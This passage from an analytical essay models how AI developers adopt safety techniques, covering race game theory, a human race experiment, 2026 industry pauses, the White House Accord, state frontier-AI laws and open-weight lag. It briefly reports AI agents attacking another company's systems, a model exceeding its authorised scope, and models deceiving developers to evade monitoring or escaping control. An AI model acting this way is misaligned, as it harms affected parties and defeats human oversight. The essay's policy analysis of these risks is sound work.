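- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are possible equilibria.
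- Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing under all circumstances does not.

One example has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that holds back for a while against a rival that always races ends up slightly worse off than if it had raced from the start (0.3396 against 0.3448, relative to its initial profit). If safety research advanced at 0.9 of full speed, the cutoffs would drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would sustain restraint.

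A firm that paces must be able to tell whether its rival is doing the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's simplest arrangement, both firms pace until one departs from the agreement, then race forever. Secret progress weakens the threat of a race, because if a new model stays inside the company for some time before release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices.

Their formulas give the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained. This lag is much shorter when the hazard is lower, so the firms can tolerate much less secrecy when there is less danger. With the example's parameters, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag is about 0.61 units of the model's time. In that time, a racing firm could more than triple the profit its technology could earn if the rival stood still. With an illustrative hazard of 0.6, the longest lag is only 0.09 units, enough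 for that profit to grow by about a fifth.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who conclude that information is harmful, but its effect depends on whether firms decide once or repeatedly. In a single decision, a team that knows a rival is close can use that knowledge only to judge how far it has to cut its precautions. Firms that decide repeatedly can use it to punish a rival that breaks an agreement. The repeated case fits AI companies better, since they release models several times a year, although it fits badly near the end of a race that someone expects to win for good.

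A lead also has different effects in the models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can give up some of its lead to improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits for the follower to catch up. A larger lead makes the leader less willing to stop, because it would wait longer and forgo more growth. If the safety threshold is too far behind, the leader keeps racing.

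### A race game with real people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a technology company. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won a prize worth £2.

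Unsafe choices increased the risk of a setback, in which the winner lost everything earned in the race. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the standardised difference was negligible (0.03). The experimenters added the 10% group later, and its differences from the other two groups were small to moderate (0.34 and 0.32). People's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played.

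The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis and is fragile. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of disadvantage multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.34, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) in a model that includes the player's first choice and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that omits it. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

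The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the same model, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.83, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the multiplier was 1.33 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect differences in recklessness between pairs.

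Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have played without one. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The players were anonymous and the stakes were small, conditions very different from those in which executives make decisions. The result modestly supports modelling developers' decisions as linked, so that one company's choice to skip a technique lowers the chance that its closest rival uses it.

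### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic once pledged unconditionally to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its February 2026 policy dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader gives up some of its lead for safety. A modeller who had relied on the old pledge would have set W for a pause far too high in a close race, the situation that matters most.

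The companies did pause some work later in the year. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after incidents of its own. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

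Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so OpenAI was willing to accept a slowdown of up to that size while it had strong rivals. But 4% is a poor estimate of the company's normal W. The pause came after a public failure, when OpenAI's leaders presumably thought the danger was greater than they had before, and customers and politicians were watching. It also covered only part of the company's training. Anthropic was pausing some of its own work at around the same time, so each company lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone.

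Shelving a model could cost far more than a two-week pause, but an agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, so OpenAI would probably have accepted some of the loss even without any concern about catastrophe. None of these cases shows what a company would give up for a technique that addresses a danger nobody has yet seen.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for companies to slow capabilities development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on it. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

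The race models can explain these statements without assuming much goodwill. A company that would accept a delay of 11 months under a common rule, but only ten days alone, has good reason to ask for the rule. Bueno de Mesquita makes the same point to UChicago News, where he says he thinks companies' calls for regulation need not be "acts of public-minded restraint". The evaluators slow a company down very little, so the pledge is weak evidence of a higher W. They would help with pacing by shortening the time before rivals learn of secret progress, but only if they had permission to report what they see.

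### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not mention how fast companies develop AI.

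Gan concludes that the audits won't slow the race, since every company still gains as much as before from speeding up. A voluntary promise about speed would not hold either, because each company would gain by exceeding the agreed pace. The audits could still lower risk by increasing safety effort. If they led every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk in the model would fall from 75% to 54%, even after the companies responded by racing harder. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the risk to 4%.

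That verdict is harsh for an agreement that doesn't try to control speed, and Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't cover how well the auditing would work. For adoption, the accord's main promise is that all six companies take on similar burdens together. In Gan's contest only differences in arrival dates affect the prize, so if every company spends a month on the same safeguard, no company's odds fall. The accord could therefore raise W for monitoring and testing without changing the pace of research.

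It would do so only if each company expected the others to comply. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may not notice if a company skimps, and a company that suspects others of skimping has a reason to do the same. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could help, although meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns.

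### Making adoption depend on the lead

A modeller can include all this by letting W vary with a developer's lead. As before, a lead of L months allows a slowdown of up to L / (T + L), where T is the months of full-speed work remaining. A simple form for the median W is then

m(L) = m₀ + u × L / (T + L)

Here m₀ is what the developer will pay when it has no lead, and u is the share of its lead that it will spend on safety. The threshold formula turns m(L) into a chance of adoption. With illustrative values of m₀ = 1%, u = 0.5, T = 24 months and σ = 1, the results are:

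| Lead | Median W | Adoption at a 5% tax | Adoption at a 1% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 month | 3.0% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 3 months | 6.6% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 6 months | 11.0% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 12 months | 17.7% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Competition matters much more for the expensive technique. A six-month lead raises its adoption about fifteenfold, while adoption of the cheap one merely doubles.

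The value of u is very uncertain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with E = 1, the leader uses its whole lead for safety, so u would be 1. Gan's formulas imply a much lower value, because a leader still gains from extending its lead. Under those formulas, the technique that was worth ten days' delay to a company level with its rivals is worth about 12 days to one that is a year ahead of both, and about 18 days to one that is two years ahead. Anthropic's policy suggests that at least one company thinks its lead should matter, but we can't tell from it how much of that lead the company would use.

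Only one developer can be in front, so *a* also depends on the weights, which are each developer's share of the risk. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and two other developers have no lead. If the leader accounts for 40% of the risk, *a* at a 5% tax is 0.4 × 0.78 + 0.6 × 0.05, or about 0.35. If it accounts for 80%, *a* is about 0.64. The 80% weight is right if nearly all the danger comes from the most capable system, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. The 40% weight is closer to Gan's assumption that every company adds to the hazard. If all three developers were level, *a* would be 0.05 with either set of weights.

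Adoption estimates need a further adjustment when rivals also adopt the technique, because a developer with close rivals mainly fears the part of the tax that those rivals don't bear. Suppose three equally matched developers consider a technique with a 5% tax, and each expects the others to bear the equivalent of a 4% tax. If only the relative loss matters, each faces an effective tax of 1%, and adoption rises from 0.05 to 0.50. That is an upper estimate, since some losses, such as lost sales or extra computing power, remain even when every developer adopts. The developers' decisions would also be linked, because if one withdrew, the others would face a tax closer to the full 5%. A modeller should therefore treat 0.50 as an average over cases where nearly everyone adopts and cases where almost nobody does.

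## Laws and mandates that require safety measures

A mandate is a legal duty to use a safety measure or to reach a safety result. It can bring in developers that would never pay the alignment tax voluntarily, so a research value model can include it by replacing a with

a + (1 − a) × L × k × v

- L is the chance that the law is in force in time.
- k is the share of the remaining risk that the law covers with a duty that calls for this particular technique.
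- v is faithful compliance, the share of that covered risk where developers really do what the duty calls for.

With illustrative values of a = 0.2, L = 0.5, k = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the mandate adds 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.10, which raises adoption from 0.20 to about 0.30. The research programme from the first worked example would then be worth about 2,200 microdooms instead of 1,500.

In this example, k has the most room to improve. Raising it to 1, so that the duty covers all of the remaining risk, would raise adoption to 0.44, compared with 0.39 if the law were certain and 0.36 if compliance were perfect. If k is zero, adoption stays at 0.20 regardless of the law's likelihood or developers' compliance.

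Both k and v refer only to the risk that voluntary adoption leaves uncovered. In the earlier example, four careful developers already use the technique and a reckless one accounts for 80% of the risk. A law that applies only to the careful four has k = 0. If a law applies to the reckless developer, v has to describe that developer's behaviour, so an estimate of v based on companies that welcome regulation will be too high.

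L has to account for laws that start late as well as bills that fail. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of passing and surviving, and the risk is spread evenly over six years. If the law takes effect only after the first year, five-sixths of the risk is still to come, so L is 0.6 × 5/6, or 0.5.

### What the laws call for

As of December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI require developers to have a process for managing catastrophic risk and to disclose parts of it. None of these laws requires a specific alignment technique.

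| Law | What it requires | Whom it covers | When it binds | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Process: test models, assess and mitigate systemic risk, report serious incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
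| California SB 53 | Process and disclosure: publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
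| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | As in California | Framework and audits from January 2028 | As in New York |
| California SB 813 | Nothing compulsory: sets up outside bodies to assess AI systems | Developers that volunteer | From January 2027 | None for staying out |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a result, because developers must mitigate systemic risk as well as describe how they handle it. It also covers more models than California's law, since its threshold is a tenth of California's (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission can ask a developer to add safety measures if an evaluation raises serious concerns, and it can restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission could therefore in principle insist on a particular technique, but the Act doesn't name one.

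The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific about techniques. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its examples of suitable measures include filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse some requests. Developers choose among these and other measures according to the risk.

California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" subjects that include mitigations for catastrophic risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more, because the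 developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them.

The New York and Illinois laws include a requirement close to alignment, which is that a developer's framework must cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A developer could respond with a monitor that reads every action, tight limits on what its AI agents may do, or a few paragraphs about staff review. An estimate of k for the monitor should count only the risk at developers that the laws would push towards using it, which is probably a small part of the risk the laws cover on paper.

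According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the Illinois law applies to effectively any major frontier developer in the world, because it covers anyone whose models are accessible in the state. But a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a frontier model and stay under the $500 million revenue threshold, in which case it would have to do very little beyond producing a basic report on each model it releases and reporting serious incidents.

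### Holding developers to their own promises

The state laws can still affect adoption, because they penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. Once a company states in its framework that it monitors all its internal agents, quietly switching off the monitor becomes a violation. This works even if legislators don't know the technique exists. Suppose competitive pressure would cut voluntary adoption from 0.2 to 0.1 over a few years, and the law prevents half of those lapses. Adoption would then end up at 0.15.

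The protection is weak, though, because a developer in New York or Illinois can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such a rule would have required Anthropic to explain its February 2026 decision to drop its unconditional pledge to pause, but wouldn't have prevented it. Penalising companies for breaking promises also gives them a reason to make vaguer ones.

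Under New York and Illinois law, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer has to report the incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it happened. These reports could give other developers and regulators early evidence of danger. However, a developer with a poor monitor may never learn of the deception, so the duty does little to encourage better monitoring and could discourage it.

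Illinois also checks companies' claims by requiring yearly independent audits, and it is the only one of the three states to do so (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs and assesses the company's internal controls. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

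The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules. A company that perfectly follows a modest framework should pass. In the formula, the audits would raise v but leave k about the same.

One clause in all three state laws could raise k without a new statute. It requires developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a technique became a recognised standard, a company that left it out would be under pressure to explain why.

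California's SB 813 may help produce such standards. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, working groups convened under the law will identify safety standards and effective ways to evaluate AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. The standards may take a while, since the bill gave the state agency until January 2028 to start selecting and regulating the assessors, according to a CalMatters summary from before it passed.

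With illustrative values of L = 0.9, k = 0.05 and v = 0.6 for a technique that these laws don't name, adoption would rise from 0.20 to 0.22. A modeller who set k to 0.9 only because the laws cover nearly every major developer would estimate adoption at 0.59.

### Penalties and the chance that the laws survive

The state penalties are small compared with the alignment tax on an expensive technique. For example, if a company has $10 billion in revenue, a technique that costs 1% of revenue costs $100 million a year. New York's $3 million penalty is 0.03% of revenue, so even a certain fine wouldn't make the technique worth using. An EU fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million, enough to justify using the technique if the company expected at least a one-in-three chance of being fined in full. Still, v could be higher than the state figures suggest, because the state fines apply to each violation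 and companies also care about lawsuits and bad publicity.

Both states originally planned larger penalties. New York's March 2026 amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists a penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to SB 53.

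New York also dropped its strongest rule. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, the version that the governor signed in December 2025 prohibited deployments that posed risks of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban. The ban might have forced a developer to adopt whatever technique made its model safe enough to deploy, so the amendment lowered k as well as the fine.

Legislators often weaken a bill to pass it, so L and k tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict bill has L = 0.1 and k = 0.8, and a mild one has L = 0.9 and k = 0.05. L × k is then 0.08 for the strict bill and 0.045 for the mild one. A modeller who multiplied the mild bill's chance of passing (L) by the strict bill's k would get 0.72, which is at least nine times the correct value for either bill.

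State AI laws may not last, because Congress could override them. As of 2 December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The original version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

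That version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will control both houses from January, which improves its chances of passing, but the Republican co-sponsor hasn't agreed to the changes and the full text isn't public.

White House opposition has already stopped one state bill, a Utah measure that would have required public safety plans from large frontier developers. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. Broadband Breakfast's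 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". L should therefore be below 1 even for a law that has already been enacted.

### Satisfying the regulator

Buck Shlegeris's distinction between what is safe and what satisfies an outside party applies to every mandate. In the Redwood Research essay, he calls the difficulty of writing specific safety measures into law "a huge mess". Legislators have to choose the measures in advance and favour those that outsiders can verify, and companies can lobby to change the wording.

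A rule might require developers to reduce the danger from their internal AI agents. An auditor can check that a monitor exists and that somebody reads its alerts. Checking whether a new training method has made a model honest is much harder, since a deceptive model might give the same answers as an honest one. A developer that mainly wants to pass the audit will choose the monitor and may set its alert threshold so high that alerts rarely interrupt anyone.

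Mandating a weaker technique can still reduce risk overall if the mandate raises adoption enough. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest-training method has e = 0.5 but only a = 0.2, so it removes 10% of the relevant risk. If a mandate leads to a monitor with e = 0.2 covering 90% of the risk, the monitor removes 18%. The law then reduces risk even if every developer that used the training method drops it to save money. If the monitor's e is only 0.1, it removes 9%, and the same switch slightly increases risk. Shlegeris's argument is therefore a reason to estimate e for the technique that the law would lead companies to adopt, in the form they would actually use.

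Instead of requiring particular techniques, regulators could cap the takeover risk a company may impose each year at some percentage, which would leave developers free to find the most efficient way to comply. Shlegeris doubts that such a rule would work. He expects companies to impose something like 10% or 20% a year, and he thinks a government that believed this would take far more drastic action than arguing over the limit. If a company certified that it was under the limit, he would almost surely conclude that its risk assessment was wrong.

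He is probably right about numerical limits on takeover risk, because nobody can measure that risk well enough to enforce a limit. The argument is weaker against rules about narrower results. A regulator could, for example, require a company's monitor to catch a minimum share of planted sabotage attempts, and have outsiders run the test. Companies would tune their monitors to the test, but they would find it harder to pass with a monitor that does nothing.

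### The case for a common rule

The main counterargument is that a mandate removes much of the competitive disadvantage of safety measures. In Gan's model, a company accepts a far longer delay under a rule that binds all companies than it would on its own. This argument addresses whether companies can adopt any safety technique and stay competitive, not Shlegeris's concern about which technique they choose.

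The effect on v could be large. Suppose again that the median W is 1% with σ = 1, that the technique has a 5% tax, and that breaking the law carries an expected penalty equivalent to a 0.5% tax. If a developer expects its rivals to comply and bear the equivalent of 4%, it loses only 1% relative to them, or 0.5% once it subtracts the penalty it avoids. Among developers that wouldn't have adopted the technique voluntarily, about 74% would then comply. If each expects its rivals to ignore the law, the net cost is 4.5% and only about 1% would comply. (These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that only relative losses matter.)

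The same law with the same fine could therefore succeed or fail depending on whether companies believe it binds everyone. Public audit reports help because they let rivals see whether a competitor is skimping on safety. Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The White House Accord has no such requirement and, because it is voluntary, affects *a* rather than *L*.

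Some companies' conduct fits this argument. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the California committee's analysis. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, told the panel that the industry wants one consistent national standard. But a leading developer gives up very little by supporting these laws. The New York legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them published consistent or sufficient information. Support for a rule that mostly codifies existing practice is weak evidence that companies would support one that imposed a 5% alignment tax.

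A common rule also doesn't help a company that wants to do more than the rule requires. If the law requires only a monitor, a company that uses the honest-training method still bears the extra alignment tax alone. The reply is therefore a good argument for mandating strong techniques, but it is much less reassuring if legislators have already chosen a weak one because compliance is easier to verify.

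### Research that makes a mandate possible

Legislators can hardly require a technique that doesn't exist, and they will be reluctant to require one that might ruin the companies they regulate. Research can remove both obstacles. For instance, Anthropic's estimate that its newer classifiers add about 1% to computing costs would make it harder for another large developer to claim that it can't afford to screen conversations.

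L should be the chance of a timely law given that the research succeeds, because the research value model already multiplies everything by s, the chance of technical success. Suppose s = 0.3, and a law would have a 50% chance if the technique worked and no chance otherwise. The overall chance of the law is 15%, but a modeller who sets L to 0.15 instead of 0.5 counts the risk of technical failure twice and gets adoption of 0.23 instead of 0.30.

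Showing that a technique is feasible can be valuable even when it doesn't improve the technique. If L would be 0.2 without a full-scale demonstration and 0.5 with one, the demonstration raises adoption in the illustrative programme from 0.24 to 0.30, which is worth about 430 microdooms. Research can also lower L by showing that a popular proposal doesn't work, which may be just as useful if the proposal would have displaced something better.

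Under the existing laws, new findings can change the requirements only in limited ways. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update key definitions, such as "frontier model", in light of the scientific literature, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. New York's regulator can write rules to implement its law and can consider further reporting and publication requirements. Neither power is an obvious way to require a new technique, so even if a researcher proves that one works, requiring it would probably still take the standards clause or a new law.

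A law can sometimes require a safety measure before anyone has proved it feasible. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered a 90% cut in some car emissions before manufacturers had a reliable way to achieve it. Catalytic converters arrived within a few years, though the government had to extend the deadlines. Regulators could set this requirement because they could measure exhaust emissions. For a future mandate on misaligned AI, the most useful research may be a reliable test for misalignment, because a legislature could then require AI systems to pass it and leave developers to find the technique.

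## How techniques spread between developers, and who is left out

Diffusion, the spread of a technique from the developer or researcher who has it to others, limits how much of the risk the technique can cover and how soon. Developers can't adopt a technique they have never heard of, and it isn't useful to require one by law if only its inventor knows how to run it.

### Routes and obstacles

Publishing a paper is the easiest way to spread a technique, since every developer can read it on the same day. But companies may leave out details that would help their rivals. They also have a safety reason to withhold some details, because a full description of a monitor would help an attacker evade it.

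Competition also distorts which safety techniques developers publish. A company gains if its rivals adopt a safeguard that makes their products worse or more expensive, so it has a motive to publish techniques with a high alignment tax. It also has a motive to withhold techniques that improve its product, which are the ones its rivals would most want to adopt.

Even good publications may not change much. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

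Released code and datasets reduce the development tax for the next developer, but they can be hard to reuse because companies' models and internal systems differ. The SafeChain safety examples, for instance, reduced accuracy much more in some reasoning models than in others. A developer whose model lost a lot of accuracy might reject the technique, when it only needed to rewrite the examples to suit that model.

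People who change employers bring knowledge that never gets into papers, such as which alert threshold produced too many false alarms. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can pass on, and people who worked at a secretive company may have seen only their own team's part of the system.

Safety researchers may also mostly move from careless companies to careful ones, taking their knowledge away from the places where it could do the most good. One participant in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside* had talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employer was not cautious enough. Most had found it very unpleasant to work there and expected their research to go better elsewhere. The participant usually advises such people to stay if the company has very few safety staff, but makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would try to use reasonable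 techniques anyway.

Outside evaluators who test several companies' models can spread both tests and fixes, as far as their contracts allow. Companies can also test each other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's public models that year. A test can spread this way without either company revealing how it trains its models. But the exchange didn't cover models used only inside the companies, and finding a weakness in a rival's model doesn't fix it. Other forms of collaboration listed in the paper include sharing reports of incidents and near misses, and pooling computing power so that smaller developers can do more safety testing.

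A careful company can also design research for a less careful one to use. Buck Shlegeris suggests in *Ten people on the inside* that if the leading developer is irresponsible, responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize this over making their own systems safer. Suppose the leader accounts for 70% of the total risk and a careful follower for 5%. A technique that halves the risk from any developer that uses it on everything it builds would remove 2.5% of the total if the follower used it, and 35% if the leader did. Designing it for the leader would therefore remove more risk in expectation if the leader has more than about a 7% chance of using it.

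His advice changes if several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless. He then advises worried employees at a careless company to focus on preventing a catastrophe there, and to leave research that benefits everyone to people at other companies.

Exported research has to take few resources and be easy for the leader's other staff to work with, like everything else the ten employees propose. One commenter added that an irresponsible company might distrust research done elsewhere and also prevent its own staff from publishing evidence of danger. Another pointed out that companies keep some information about their capabilities private, so one company can't easily be sure that another is far ahead. A careful company that wrongly thinks it is level with the leader may keep protecting its own systems when it should be exporting research.

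### The adoption curve

Economists often describe the spread of a new technology with a logistic curve. Uptake is slow at first, speeds up as users copy one another, and then levels off:

a(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − D)))

- K is the ceiling, the level that adoption approaches in the end.
- r is the speed, which sets how steeply adoption climbs.
- D is the delay, the time adoption takes to reach half its ceiling.

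In 1957, Zvi Griliches fitted curves of this kind to American farmers' adoption of hybrid corn and found that the ceiling, speed and starting date differed between regions. For AI safety, the ceiling K depends on what developers are willing to pay and what the law requires, while r and D depend mostly on the routes above.

If the danger comes from one system, the relevant level of adoption is the height of the curve on the day a developer deploys that system. The table shows adoption of an illustrative technique with K = 0.8, r = 0.25 per month and D = 18 months, first for a short deadline and a long one, and then with various improvements.

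| | Deployment at month 12 | Deployment at month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Ceiling raised to 1 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Delay cut to 12 months | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Everything happens twice as fast | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Under the original curve and the other factors from the first worked example, the research is worth about 1,100 microdooms if the dangerous system arrives at month 12 and 5,900 if it arrives at month 36. The deadline also affects which improvement a funder should pay for. With 12 months to go, a funder should pay for engineers who help developers install the technique, because persuading the last holdouts would add almost nothing in time. With 36 months, persuading the holdouts would bring nearly all the remaining gain.

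In the last row, r doubles and D halves, because representing faster diffusion requires changing both. Doubling r alone would lower adoption at month 12 to 0.04, since a steeper curve with the same halfway point starts lower.

The deployment date is unknown, and putting the average date into the formula gives the wrong value for expected adoption. If months 12 and 36 are equally likely, expected adoption is 0.47, but the curve gives 0.65 at month 24. The curve is also smoother than real adoption, which jumps each time one of the handful of frontier developers decides to adopt a technique. It is best read as an average over the possible outcomes of those decisions.

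### Why counting adopters misleads

If three developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. A technique that halves each developer's risk would lower this to 7.3% if all three used it and to 9.7% if two did. Two adopters therefore give about two thirds of the full benefit, in proportion to their number.

If the developer that abstains instead has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk without the technique is 27.8%, and universal use would lower it to 14.4%. If only the two careful developers use the technique, adoption is still two out of three, but the risk falls only to about 24%, providing 29% of the full benefit.

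If only the reckless developer used the technique, the risk would fall to 18.8%, or 68% of the full benefit. One adopter would then be worth more than twice as much as the other two together. (All of these risks are illustrative.)

The weighted formula for *a* gives 33% for the two careful developers, slightly more than 29%, because preventing a catastrophe at a careful developer makes no difference if the reckless one causes a catastrophe anyway. The gap grows with the reckless developer's risk.

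### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Each person or company that runs a copy decides which safety techniques to keep, so the original developer can't adopt a technique on everyone's behalf. How much this matters depends partly on how soon open-weight models can match the capabilities of the best closed ones.

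Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly put the lag between closed and open-weight models at three to eight months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the average lag for 2026 is six months.

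The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On AISI's shorter tasks, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the same model about eight months behind in overall capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

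The lag also changes from week to week. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind.

The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models harder to public benchmarks, and notes that companies with closed models don't always release their best. Private tests may also overstate the gap, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions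 may perform worse.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the lag could grow to nine months. The US has tightened Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and closed developers are making it harder to train other models on their models' outputs.

The exact lag may matter less for adoption than how much of the risk comes from open-weight models once they catch up. Suppose a capability is dangerous for 24 months, until society has defences against it, and the risk is spread evenly over that time. Every closed developer uses a safety technique, nobody running an open-weight model does, and open-weight models carry half of the risk after they reach the capability. The highest possible *a* is then 0.56 with a lag of three months and 0.69 with a lag of nine. If open-weight models carried only a tenth of the risk after catching up, it would be 0.91 and 0.94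 for the same two lags.

The right share depends on the type of catastrophe. An AI system that escapes human control might do so within a few months of becoming able to, when only closed developers have such systems. Criminals who want to use AI for hacking can wait for a model they can download. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for cyber defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

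### Safeguards after release

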